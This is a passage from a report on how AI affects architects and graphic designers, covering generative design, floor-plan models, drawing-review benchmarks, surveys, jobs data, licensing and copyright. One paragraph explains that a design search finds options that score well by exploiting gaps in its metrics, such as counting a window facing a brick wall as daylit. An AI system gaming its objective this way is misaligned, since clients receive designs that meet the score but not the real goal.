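In option B, each floor covers 600 square metres, and a strip of 28 by 3 metres in the middle is more than 6 metres from any window. That leaves 516 square metres, or 86%, in daylight. In the second round, the software might lengthen option E to 40 metres and cut its depth to 22.5 metres. The new option, G, has the same 3,600 square metres, but 67% of it is in daylight, so E drops out and the best set becomes B, D, G and F.

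All four designs use the full length of the plot, so the only choice left is the depth. The software can't make that choice. At an annual rent of $300 per square metre, design F would bring in $720,000 a year more than design B, and the client has to decide whether B's better daylight is worth the lost rent.

An architect could have worked this out on paper, but the method becomes useful when a design has too many options to check by hand. Ten adjustable numbers with 20 possible values each, for example, make about ten trillion combinations. That is typically too many for a computer to score one by one, so programs typically use a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters the best options over many rounds.

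The quality of the designs the search finds depends on how well the scores measure good design. In the example, a window that faces a brick wall two metres away counts as daylight, and the floor area doesn't account for stairs and lifts. A good search will find designs that score well because of such gaps.

### The Toronto office

An early full-scale example of generative design is the Toronto office that Autodesk, which makes the drafting program AutoCAD, opened for its own staff in 2017. The Living, a design studio that Autodesk owns, asked employees whom they needed to sit near and what surroundings they liked to work in. It then had software generate about 10,000 layouts and score each on six goals: closeness to colleagues, fit with people's working preferences, chances to meet others, low distraction, daylight and views. The designers compared the best layouts, chose one and refined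 it by hand.

The project showed that the method could handle a real office with conflicting goals, but not that it saves labour, since a team had to devise and program all six scores for a single client. Autodesk, which sells design software, also had no conventionally designed version of the office for comparison. Few clients would pay for this much preparation unless they were planning many similar buildings, such as hotels or blocks of flats.

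### Generative AI for buildings

Generative AI learns from examples what buildings and plans look like, and produces a new one from a written request without searching for the design that scores best. An architect doesn't need to write formulas, but has no assurance that the result is good or even possible.

How much of an architect's work AI replaces depends on the kind of output it produces. An image generator can make a convincing picture of a building, but the picture has no dimensions, so someone still has to design the building. A language model can write a floor plan as a list of rooms and corner points, which a program can measure. A building information model holds more detail. Each wall, door and pipe is an object with a size, a material and a position, and design software can generate the drawings from the model. An AI agent can work on such a model by operating the software, for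 example by placing a wall, running a check and moving the wall if necessary.

Agents still struggle with this last kind of work, as they did with the bathroom in the Remote Labor Index. But an agent can run a generative design program, which would remove much of the labour that made the Toronto project expensive. It could write the daylight formula, run the search and explain the best set to the client, although the architect would still have to notice problems like the brick wall.

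### Tests on floor plans

Small specialised models now draw simple floor plans better than large general ones. *FLOORA* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of such models from Autodesk's research group. Given the outline of a block of flats, the models divide a floor into flats, corridors and cores (the shafts for stairs and lifts). They write the plan in a compact language, in which one example takes 642 characters, compared with more than 10,000 in the industry's standard file format.

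The researchers first trained the models on 4.1 million synthetic plans, plus rotated copies. Practising architects then rated and ranked four plans for each building outline and corrected the best one, which produced 10,000 corrected plans and 90,000 comparisons. Finally, the researchers rewarded the model for plans that fit the architects' preferences and passed automatic checks, such as whether the spaces stayed inside the outline, covered all of it and did not overlap.

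The smaller model, with about 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), beat much larger leading models in up to 92% of AI-judged comparisons on outlines of real North American buildings. People chose its plan as the best in 89.3% of evaluations. Both results compare it only with other AI models, so they don't show how often an architect would accept its plans. The plans also leave out doors, furniture and pipes and place everything on a 10-centimetre grid, so they are good enough for a concept but can't be used for construction.

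FLOORA also combines generative AI with generative design. Its first training examples came from TileGPT, an earlier system that searches for high-scoring layouts made of tiles, and its automatic checks serve the same purpose as the limits and scores in a search. *Generative Floor Plan Design with LLMs via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a similar method for a stricter task, in which the user specifies each room's size and which rooms must connect. The paper also introduces new measures of how well a plan follows such instructions, because few existed.

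### Tests on drawings and code checks

Reading construction drawings is harder for AI than sketching plans. *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 196 review tasks based on real drawing sets, mostly from public projects. Experts planted errors in many of the tasks, such as a reference to a detail that didn't exist or a value in the specifications that contradicted the drawings. The agents ran on models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and could search files, write code and look at images of the pages.

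The AI models often failed before they could reason about a drawing because they couldn't find the right sheet. Text search works badly on drawings, where the meaning of a note depends on the line that connects it to a wall. When the models had tools that extract the text, layout and references from each sheet, their scores rose by 32 points on technical questions about details and by 21 points on finding conflicts between drawings and specifications. Scores fell by 3.6 points on checking whether a note described the right object, but that is a difference of about two tasks in 56 (14 tasks for each of four models) and could easily be chance.

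Several of the researchers work for Nomic, which makes the tools. Each agent had only one try per task. The models are now several releases old, and today's would probably do better, particularly at finding the sheet. *AECV-Bench* (2026) tested how well models read floor plans and other drawings. According to Mankodiya and colleagues, it found that models are useful document assistants but weak at interpreting symbols. Plans show a door as an arc and a line, so a model that misreads symbols can miscount the doors.

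Checking a design against building codes takes both measurement and judgment. American accessibility standards require most doors to have a clear opening of at least 32 inches. A program can check 400 doors in a second, but if it reads the width of the door panel instead of the opening, it will pass a 32-inch door whose opening is about 30 inches. Other rules let an official accept an equally safe alternative, but someone has to argue for it. Governments can make the measurable part easier by requiring standard files, as Italy did with invoices. Singapore has been phasing in CORENET X, a portal that takes a digital building model and runs some of the checks automatically.

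### What architects say about AI

In annual member surveys by the Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA), the share of practices using AI rose from 41% in 2024 to 59% in 2025 and 74% in 2026. The Construction Industry Council's *AI adoption reaches tipping point across UK architecture* (2026) describes the 74% as practices that use AI for most projects, while Croft and Benz's *RIBA AI Report 2026 charts the growing role of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes them as practices that use it at least occasionally. The second reading is more likely, because the RIBA report's figures by practice size (over 90% of large practices, 84% of medium ones and 63% of small ones) refer to use on at least some projects.

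The most common use of AI is still making early pictures of a design, which 56% of AI users do. But 40% use it to check standards and regulations, and 24% use it for specifications or technical design. These tasks are closer to the expensive part of the job. About three quarters report higher productivity, while only 17% think their designs are better.

In the 2026 survey, 59% of practices expected AI to reduce staff across the profession. Workplace Insight's *UK architects embrace AI more and more, although concerns about creativity remain* reports that only 18% expected job losses in 2025. The two questions may have been worded differently, so the share may not have tripled, but such a large gap probably reflects some real change in opinion. Respondents were predicting changes at other firms as well as their own, and CIC notes that there is no clear evidence yet of AI-related staff cuts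 across the sector.

American figures are older. The American Institute of Architects' *The Architect's Journey to Specification 2024* (2025) found that 6% of architects regularly used AI for work. According to Construction Dive, a trade news site, 53% had experimented with it and 8% of firms had implemented it. In Engineering Management Institute's *The Present & Future of Work in Engineering & Architecture* (2026), 88% of more than 300 engineers and architects surveyed used AI at work and 21% used it daily. That sample mixes two professions, so it is a poor guide to how fast architects have adopted AI. The gap between 8% of American firms and 41% of British practices in 2024 is also weak evidence of a difference between the two countries, because "has implemented" is a much stricter test than "uses occasionally".

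### Jobs and pay

The United States had 123,600 architects in 2024, with median pay of $96,690. BLS projected that the number of jobs would grow by 4,800, or 4%, from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. In *Architects*, BLS acknowledges that building models and AI are making design work more efficient, but expects architects to use the time saved to take part in more of the building process. BLS similarly expects accountants to spend more time on advice. For architects, this shift depends on clients paying for the extra involvement.

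Drafters earned a median of $65,380 in 2024, about a third less than architects. An architect who can get a correct set of drawings from software doesn't need to send a sketch to a drafter, but a drafter with the same software still can't seal the drawings. If AI agents learn to handle whole drawing sets, drafters' jobs are likely to disappear before architects' jobs, though many drafters work for engineers and manufacturers instead of architects.

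Recent changes in employment are small. AIA's *Architecture firm billings continue to contract heading into 2026* (2026) reports that American architectural services gained a net 1,300 jobs in 2025. The industry then lost 900 jobs between January and June 2026, according to Metal Architecture's *Architecture firms remain stuck in prolonged billings downturn* (2026). That loss is less than half a percent of the industry's workforce of roughly 200,000. Pay has been weak too. Building Design+Construction's *Small architectural firm leaders had salary declines from 2023 to 2025* (2026) reports that staff architects and junior staff at small firms earned 4.4% more in 2025 than in 2023, slightly less than the rise in consumer prices, while the firms' leaders took pay cuts.

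### AI or the building slump

Demand for architects' work depends heavily on interest rates, because most clients borrow to build. The yearly interest on a $20 million loan is $800,000 at 4% and $1.6 million at 8%, and many projects that make sense at 4% don't at 8%. The US Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by July 2023.

AIA and the software company Deltek ask firms every month whether their billings rose, fell or stayed the same. Their index adds the share of firms with a rise to half the share with no change. If 20% report a rise, 50% no change and 30% a fall, the index is 20 + 25 = 45. A score below 50 means billings fell at more firms than they rose, but the index doesn't measure the size of the changes.

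Design and Build with Metal's *AIA Survey Finds Demand For Design Services Dropped Considerably In October* (2022) reports a billings score of 47.7 for October 2022, the first decline since January 2021. ChatGPT came out a month later, so AI can't have started the slump. McBride's *Architecture firm billings continued to decline in October* (2026) reports a score of 44.9 for October 2026 and says billings had not been consistently positive for more than four years.

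High interest rates don't explain all of the decline in billings either. The Federal Reserve began to cut rates in September 2024, and Design and Build with Metal's *Architecture Firm Billings Continuing To Decline According To Latest AIA Survey* (2024) quotes AIA's chief economist at the time as saying that many clients were still holding back. Rates fell further in late 2025, but billings kept falling. Perhaps clients now use AI instead of hiring architects, or firms charge less because they need fewer hours.

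Differences in billings by region and type of building count against AI as a main cause. In October 2026, billings scores ranged from 40.1 in the Northeast to 49.8 in the West, and from 42.5 for institutions such as schools to 51.0 for commercial and industrial work. AI is available everywhere, so it would be odd for it to affect the West so much less than the Northeast.

Builders are also struggling. The chief economist of Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade association, blames a fall in contractors' future work on worsening prospects for the 88% without data centre contracts (Obando, 2026, *Construction backlog growth streak snapped in October*). Generative design probably didn't cause this fall, because it doesn't reduce how much construction clients need.

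In AIA's *ABI June 2026* (2026), a 210-person firm says it has won projects that haven't begun because of worries about geopolitics, interest rates and the economy. AI may have taken a little work from architects too, but the slump is large enough to hide it. Whether firms rehire when construction recovers will be a better test of AI's effect.

### The seal and who controls the work

Every American state requires architects to have a licence. The architect signs and seals the final drawings, usually with a stamp that shows her name and licence number, and officials generally won't grant a permit for a larger building without this seal. If a stair turns out to be too narrow for people to escape a fire, she can be sued and lose her licence.

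The model law of the National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB), which many states follow at least in part, requires an architect to have "responsible control" of the drawings she seals. She must control them and know their content in detail while they are being prepared, and checking the finished drawings is generally not enough. The rule exists to stop "plan stamping", in which an architect sells her seal to someone who has already drawn the building. A lawyer, by contrast, can sign a brief that somebody else wrote as long as she checks it properly.

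An architect who gave an agent the brief on Monday and sealed its 200 sheets on Friday would be taking a risk, even if she had read them all. If she directed the agent at each stage, chose the structure and corrected the details, she would be in much the same position as an architect supervising interns. Boards have not yet settled many of the cases in between. Either way, the rule protects the architect in charge but not the people she used to supervise.

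The legal protection of architects has other limits. Most American states let people without a licence design small houses. In Britain the law protects the title "architect" but not the work, so anyone may design a building if it meets the regulations. According to Croft and Benz, 55% of British respondents believe AI will enable people without sufficient qualifications to design buildings. The law already allows this, and AI makes it easier for such people to produce drawings that look professional.

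### How interns would learn

Graduates must complete a paid internship, which generally lasts three years, before taking the American licensing exam. BLS describes interns preparing construction drawings, researching building codes and writing specifications, which licensed architects then edit and seal. The tools above are designed for the same tasks.

NCARB's internship programme requires 3,740 hours in six areas. The largest area, project development and documentation, takes 1,520 hours (about 41%) and includes construction drawings. Another 1,080 hours go to project planning and design. A firm that needs half as many drawing hours will have to find other work for its interns, hire fewer of them, or pay them to make drawings that software could produce.

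In RIBA's 2026 survey, 61% of members agreed that AI will make it harder for people early in their careers to gain essential skills. Some American firms are more hopeful. In AIA Architect's *The next generation of architects is entering a profession in flux* (2026), some say AI handles busywork and gives young staff more meaningful tasks, though not necessarily shorter hours. Both effects can occur at one firm. An intern who spends less time on door schedules can attend more client meetings, but she may never learn why those schedules usually contain errors.

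Architecture graduates already have some of the highest unemployment rates of any degree subject, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis cited in AIA Architect. The slump in new projects explains much of this, because it leaves firms with little for interns to do. But more than a third of American architects are over 60, so firms will need to replace them even if drawing is automated.

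Interns could also learn by looking for mistakes. AEC-Bench tests AI agents with errors that experts planted in real drawings, and a firm could set its interns the same exercise, with the advantage that someone already knows all the answers. It would teach them to check drawings, which sealing architects increasingly do. It is less certain that it would teach them to design a stair, and the licensing boards would have to decide how many of the 1,520 hours it could replace.

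## Graphic design

No law requires a licensed person to check a graphic designer's work, so a client who can get a good enough picture from software can stop hiring designers immediately. Most exposure scores leave out image generation, but the evidence of displacement is better for graphic design than for the other four professions because many designers sell their work by the job on websites that record each sale.

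A graphic designer takes a brief from the client, thinks of a concept, makes or finds the images, lays them out with the text, produces versions in every size and language, and keeps all of it in line with the client's brand. Most of the 19 tasks listed in O*NET OnLine's *Graphic Designers* concern images and layout. The list still includes photographing layouts to make prints for the client, so it is somewhat out of date.

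### How an image generator works

An image generator is trained on millions of captioned pictures. Software adds random speckles, called noise, to each picture, and the model learns to estimate the original. To make a new picture, the generator starts with noise that has no picture underneath. The model still estimates one, the generator removes a little of the noise, and these two steps repeat a few dozen times.

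At each step of this method, called diffusion, the model makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the generator exaggerates the difference. For example, if the model estimates the brightness of one dot at 0.4 without the prompt "a sunny dining room" and at 0.5 with it, a generator set to a strength of 3 uses 0.4 + 3 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.7. A higher strength makes pictures match the prompt more closely but tends to make them harsher and more alike. Since 2025 some chatbots have instead drawn pictures with the same model that processes the conversation, which helps them follow long instructions.

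Early image generators drew letters like any other shape, so the words in their pictures were mostly gibberish. Current models usually spell a headline correctly, though small print still needs proofreading. A user can upload a photograph and ask for a different background, but the model may also change other parts of the picture. To keep a consistent style, users supply reference pictures or train a small add-on to the model on a few dozen of their company's images.

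AI image generators usually produce a flat picture. A designer needs separate layers so that she can move the headline without touching the photograph, and a logo needs outlines that stay sharp at any size. Software can do much of the work of converting the picture into these forms, but somebody often has to clean up the result.

### An advert for a table

Suppose the furniture maker with 30 employees wants to advertise a new oak table for $1,290. It needs the advert in six sizes, from a leaflet to a phone screen, and each size in three languages, or 18 versions in total. The hours in the data table are invented but plausible.

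| Part of the job | Designer without AI | Designer with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Concept | 5 | 2 |
| Image making | 7 | 2 |
| Layout | 4 | 2.5 |
| 18 versions | 6 | 1.5 |
| Brand direction and checking | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 26 | 13 |

A designer making an ad for a table can use AI to add a dining room behind a photograph taken in the workshop, instead of taking the table to a rented dining room and retouching the pictures. She should still photograph the real table, because the model might draw it with slimmer legs than the one customers receive. Checking the ad takes her longer than before because she didn't place everything by hand. For example, the French headline is longer than the English one and may push the price off the phone version.

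At $60 an hour, her bill falls from $1,560 to $780, and AI augments her work. But the owner could instead upload a photograph to a chatbot and have a social media advert within an hour. He made the table, so he would notice if its legs were wrong, but he might not notice that the text is too small to read on a phone. If the advert satisfies him, AI has automated the whole job and the designer loses all $1,560.

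Small, self-contained jobs such as logos are the easiest for a client to take away from a designer. Logos and advertisements were among the few projects that AI agents did acceptably in the first round of the Remote Labor Index. A Bangladeshi designer interviewed for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI now makes one in 15 minutes at most.

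### Job posts after image generators appeared

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, measured how many jobs clients stopped offering. According to The Decoder, they used 1.4 million posts from a large freelancing platform between July 2021 and July 2023. They sorted the posts into types of work, such as writing, engineering and graphic design, and compared the types AI could do with "manual-intensive" jobs it could not.

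The comparison matters because the number of posts on a platform changes for many reasons. Suppose weekly posts for image work fell from 1,000 to 800 while posts for manual-intensive work fell from 1,000 to 960. Without image generators, posts for image work would presumably have fallen to 960 too, so the estimated effect is the drop from 960 to 800, about 17% rather than 20%. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

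Posts for image work fell by an estimated 17% after DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion came out in 2022. The 2025 research review *AI and Jobs* notes double-digit falls in graphic design and 3D modelling. Posts for writing and coding fell by 21% within eight months of ChatGPT's release. The published version of *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Management Science, 2025) adds that more freelancers then competed for each post, and that the remaining jobs in the affected categories were more complex and better paid. This would be expected if clients mostly withdrew small, simple jobs.

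The method assumes that image work and manual-intensive work would have moved together without AI. American interest rates began to rise just before the image generators arrived, and companies short of money often cut marketing early. If they cut design more than other freelance work, part of the 17% is due to interest rates. The fall in writing and coding posts weakens this explanation somewhat, because it followed a different release several months later.

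### Freelancers' jobs and earnings

A fall in job posts doesn't show what happened to the freelancers who used to answer them. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) followed Upwork freelancers and compared those in occupations that AI affected heavily with those in occupations it affected less, before and after each AI release.

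Most of their published figures concern ChatGPT and writing work. TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay* covers an early version of the study, in which affected freelancers were 1.2% less likely to get any work in a given month and took 4.7% fewer jobs. In a later summary for Brookings, an American think tank, the researchers reported losses of about 2% of contracts and 5% of earnings. They found similar effects on designers and other image workers after DALL-E 2 and Midjourney were released.

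VoxEU uses April 2022 as the starting date for image work. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 that month but kept a waiting list until September. Few clients could therefore have replaced a designer with it in the first months, so the early starting date, if anything, makes the measured effect too small.

The drop in each freelancer's contracts is much smaller than the 17% drop in posts. This may be partly because many posts never lead to a hire, and designers who lose logo jobs can take other work on the platform. People who moved into the comparison occupations would also have made it harder to find work there, which narrows the measured gap. Neither percentage measures how many designers lost their livelihoods.

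In their 2023 working paper, Hui and colleagues found no sign that a strong record of past work protected freelancers from the effects of AI, and some evidence that top freelancers lost the most. In the studies of accountants and patent lawyers, experienced people gained the most from AI, but those studies measured how well people work with AI, while Hui and colleagues measured what clients buy. A client who used to pay extra for a very good logo may now find a free one close enough.

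Freelance platforms show such effects early because clients buy one task at a time and can stop at any moment. Employed designers also attend meetings, answer emails and know who in the company has to approve a poster, so a 17% fall in freelance posts is a poor guide to what will happen to them.

### Freelancing since 2023

Both studies cover a period when image generators still misspelled headlines. Later studies have mostly found changes in the same direction. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises a 2025 study by Teutloff and colleagues, which found that demand for replaceable work such as writing and translation fell most for short jobs. In work where AI is a complement, such as machine-learning programming, skilled freelancers gained and beginners lost. Another study in the same summary found that freelancers bid on fewer jobs and that some left the platform. Averages that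 include only those who stayed may make outcomes look better than they were.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) compares Upwork posts from the first half of 2025 with those from the first half of 2026. It also compares each category's share of posts in early 2023 with its share of ChatGPT use in late 2025. Where the ChatGPT share is much larger, customers may be doing work themselves that they used to commission. AI-related posts have been shifting toward creative production. These are posts in which the client wants AI skills, requires AI tools, or wants someone to improve what AI has made. Some designers are therefore now paid to repair AI images that replaced their own work, though repairing a logo probably pays less than designing one.

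*Using the Tool That Replaces You* reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, of whom 21 used generative AI and 16 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for people. Among the 11 in design and media, ten used it and seven said it was replacing work. The sample is small and the freelancers were describing their own market, so the interviews can't measure displacement, but they count against the idea that designers lose work because they refuse to use the tools.

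Using AI tools may also weaken designers' skills. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that freelancers' skills suffer in two ways, because the market pays less for what they know and they have less time to learn anything deeply. Freelancers have to fund their own practice, whereas an architecture firm can choose to pay its interns to practice.

### Employed designers

The main American source of data on employed designers is the yearly BLS survey of employers. The 2023 figures below are from BLS tables, and the 2024 and 2025 counts are from Adobe's *The economic state of creative professions* (2026), which compiles BLS data. Adobe sells design software and an image generator, but it has little to gain from reporting a fall in its customers' employment.

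| United States | Employed graphic designers | Median pay |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 212,720 | $58,910 |
| May 2024 | 214,260 | $61,300 |
| May 2025 | 197,830 | $62,960 |

Employment fell by 16,430, or 7.7%, in the last year. Gizmodo reports a smaller fall of 4.8% among customer service representatives over the same period. The two counts use the same survey and the same definition of the job, and the gap between them is too large for sampling error to explain, since BLS put the standard error at 0.7% in 2023.

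The estimates are still not perfectly comparable, because BLS pools three years of employers' replies for each one and warns against reading the results as a time series. Pooling normally smooths out sudden changes, so a fall of 7.7% in one year suggests either that employers had been cutting jobs for more than a year, or that they or BLS had begun to classify some jobs differently. The 2026 count should help show which explanation is right.

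AI is probably not the only cause. In 2023 about 27,500 designers, or 13%, worked for printers and for publishers of newspapers, magazines and books, and much of that business has been shrinking for years. If those employers had cut a tenth of their designers in one year, those cuts would account for about a sixth of the fall. The trade was also declining well before image generators appeared. According to the chart site Voronoi, jobs at American graphic design firms fell 31% between 2000 and January 2025, while private employment grew 22%. The 31% figure includes the firms' other staff and leaves out designers who work for other kinds of companies.

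Median pay for graphic designers rose by 2.7% in the year to May 2025, about as fast as prices, and Adobe calculates that it was 1.2% lower in real terms than in 2015. But steady median pay doesn't rule out job losses, because if employers mostly cut juniors, the median rises even if nobody gets a raise.

BLS projected that the number of graphic designers would grow by 2.1% between 2024 and 2034, from 265,900 to 271,500. It reasoned that generative AI would speed up first drafts and repetitive work, which would limit demand without shrinking the occupation. The total includes the self-employed. If their number has held steady, the occupation would have to regain the 16,430 lost jobs and add about 5,600 more by 2034 to meet the projection, which looks unlikely. The announcement of the 2025–35 projections gives no figure for graphic designers, but BLS again expects generative AI to limit demand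 for some jobs in arts and design.

### The self-employed

The employer survey leaves out the self-employed, who are a large part of the profession. BLS's total of 265,900 for 2024 exceeds the survey's count by about 51,600, which suggests that roughly 19% of designers work for themselves. MyFuture's *Graphic Designers* puts the share at 23%, and Vault puts it at 18%. Data USA's *Graphic designers* gives a higher 2024 total of 278,467.

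Some of the 16,430 people missing from employers' payrolls may have gone freelance. If they all had, the number of self-employed designers would have risen by almost a third in a year, while clients on the platforms were posting less design work. BLS's wider total fell only slightly between 2022 and 2024, from 270,900 to 265,900, but it does not yet cover 2025.

### A new job or a new title

The World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,000 employers in 55 countries for its *Future of Jobs Report 2025*. According to Nossi College of Art's *Is Graphic Design Still a Good Career in 2026?*, graphic designer ranked 11th among the jobs that employers expected to decline fastest by 2030, while user interface designer was among the fastest-growing. These are employers' predictions, and Nossi has an interest in promoting design careers because it recruits design students. Still, the American count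 for 2025 is closer to the employers' view than to the growth that BLS projected.

Interface designers plan and test how people use a website or an app. The United States had 113,330 of them in May 2025, with median pay of $104,000, about 65% more than graphic designers earn. BLS projected that their number would grow 7% between 2024 and 2034. If companies were only retitling their graphic designers as interface designers, the fall in graphic design jobs would appear as growth in interface design jobs, and nobody would have lost a job.

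Renaming can't plausibly explain the whole fall. If all 16,430 people had become interface designers, that occupation would have grown from about 96,900 to 113,330 in one year. That 17% increase is more than twice the growth BLS projects for a decade. Some renaming has surely happened, and some designers may now count as marketing staff. But a person who lays out brochures can't become an interface designer just by changing her job title, because the job includes testing layouts and how a site works. AI models can also write and lay out web pages, so interface designers may soon be exposed to automation too.

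### What protects the work without a licence

The only certificates BLS mentions for graphic designers come from software vendors, and employers choose designers by their portfolios. AI makes a portfolio weaker evidence of skill, because a beginner can now fill one with polished images in a weekend. A client will learn more by asking a designer why she rejected other versions of a design.

Levanon argues that a job is vulnerable when its output needs little human judgement, accountability or relationship management. He thinks most professionals are better protected, but treats graphic designers as an exception. An advert fits his description well because the client can see at once whether they like it, and a mediocre one rarely leads to a lawsuit.

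Trust still protects some designers, mainly on large, rare jobs. A company about to put a new logo on 400 vans wants someone who understands the business, has asked whether the drivers can live with it, and will answer the phone if the colour comes out wrong. A furniture maker's sale advert runs for a few weeks, and a poor one does little harm. Trust gives much less protection on small, frequent jobs like this, which fill most freelancers' weeks.

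Large companies' brand rules make production designers' work easy to automate. These rules fix the colours, typefaces and spacing of everything a company publishes, and applying them used to keep production designers busy. An image generator may miss the exact shade of a colour, but ordinary layout software can apply it automatically, and a template can then produce thousands of versions. Designers who write the rules and decide when to break them are much less exposed.

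### Copyright in AI images

American copyright law protects only what a person has created. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the only author of a picture, so the ruling has little bearing on people who use AI as a tool.

The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that writing a prompt doesn't by itself make someone an author, because the user doesn't control how the system turns the words into a picture. People can still hold copyright in what they add, such as changes to the picture or a creative arrangement of several pictures. In 2023, for example, the Office protected the text and arrangement of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not its individual Midjourney images. It also refused to register a prize-winning picture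 for which Jason Allen had written at least 624 prompts, unless he gave up his claim to the part Midjourney had made. Allen sued in 2024.

So a competitor could probably copy the AI dining room in the table advert, but not the designer's photograph or her layout as a whole. The owner is unlikely to care about a background he'll use for six weeks. A publisher who wants a cartoon character for a series of books should care a great deal, since anyone could sell the same AI-generated character on a mug. A company can protect a logo as a trademark by using it in business, whether a person or an AI drew it, so weak copyright gives clients little reason to hire a person to design one.

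Contracts give designers somewhat more protection. Many clients require a designer to transfer the copyright in her work, so she has to make enough of it herself for copyright to exist, or tell them what she didn't make. Clients also worry that a generated picture may resemble somebody else's work. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of their characters. A designer can promise that her work is original, and the client can sue her if it isn't. Adobe and several other suppliers now offer to cover some business customers against copyright claims, which removes part of the designer's advantage.

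## Jobs and hiring in exposed occupations since 2022

Freelance platforms show when clients buy fewer design jobs, but most people in the five professions are employees, and an employer that hires fewer of them usually has more than one reason. An architecture firm may have fewer clients as well as less drawing work for its staff. Economists try to separate these causes by comparing hundreds of occupations. If AI is reducing employment, employment in highly exposed occupations should fall behind employment in less exposed ones, and the troubles of any single industry should affect the comparison less.

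The weakness of this method is that highly exposed occupations are mostly office jobs, while the least exposed are mostly manual, so anything else that has hurt office jobs more than manual ones since 2022 will look like an effect of AI.

### American payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for more than 26 million workers at American companies. The sample includes only companies that appeared in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. The paper divides occupations into five equal groups by the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues.

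Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% in the sample as a whole and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The difference is small, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no sign of displacement across the whole economy.

Since 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these workers in the most exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than it would be if it had also grown by 10%. Roughly half of that shortfall comes from lost jobs and half from missing growth. The same calculation gave a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

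A gap this large among young workers barely affects total employment. In November 2022, workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the sample, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the figures monthly with ADP. About 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups, so the gap equals roughly 0.9% of all jobs in the sample.

Since 2022, the rate at which young people leave their employers has fallen at least as much in exposed occupations as in others, so the gap in young people's employment comes from hiring. Base pay has hardly diverged between exposed and other occupations, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in some exposed jobs.

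Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic data to separate occupations by how people use Claude. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand over whole tasks. An occupation one standard deviation higher on this measure of automation lost about 10% more of its young workers. There was no such pattern where people mostly use Claude as an assistant. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason for a general hiring slump to be worst in the jobs where people delegate most to a chatbot.

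### Where the five professions fall

In the payroll study, accountants, bookkeeping clerks and paralegals are in the most exposed fifth of occupations, and lawyers and graphic designers are in the second most exposed fifth. The study lists only the 50 largest occupations in each fifth, and architects and insurance underwriters are too few to appear. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth fell about 18 percentage points behind that of the same age group in the least exposed fifth. In the second most exposed fifth, it fell about 15 points behind.

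Those are averages over more than a hundred occupations each, so they can't be used as figures for accountants or paralegals. The charts for single occupations cover jobs such as software developers, customer service representatives, stock clerks and home health aides. Software developers and customer service representatives lost many young workers, but programmers alone don't explain the estimate for the most exposed fifth, which changes by less than half a point when all computer occupations are left out.

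The age band also suits some professions better than others. Most new accountants start work at 22 or 23, so a fall in graduate hiring would show up quickly. American lawyers usually finish law school at 25 or later, so hardly any of them are in the band, and the result applies far more to paralegals than to lawyers. Accountants are also among the study's examples of occupations where people hand over whole tasks to Claude. Of the five professions, the study is most worrying for accounting, and its result is consistent with the smaller graduate intakes that the largest accounting firms have announced.

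### How firm the 19% is

The 19% figure comes from a plain comparison of two groups. To test other explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues again compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, each time adjusting for another difference between occupations. These estimates use data from companies with records back to 2018.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
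| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Adjusting for education halves the gap. Language models may be good at the sort of knowledge people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. Or graduates may be struggling for other reasons, such as the disruption to their studies during the pandemic, in which case the smaller figure is closer to the truth. The data don't show which explanation is right, and with all three adjustments the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero.

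Some of the decline also reverses an earlier boom. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then lost about 30. By late 2022 they were back at their 2018–19 relative position, and they then fell about 17 points below it.

ADP's customers aren't typical either. Few have fewer than ten employees, and a large share are manufacturers. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths for young workers was only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, and could easily have been zero. The ADP sample gave 13.2 points for a comparable period. Nearly all of the difference comes from education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, which employ many accountants, lawyers, architects and underwriters, the gap is 21.3 points in the Census survey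 and 23.1 in the ADP sample. The payroll result therefore looks sounder for most of the professions compared here than the national comparison suggests.

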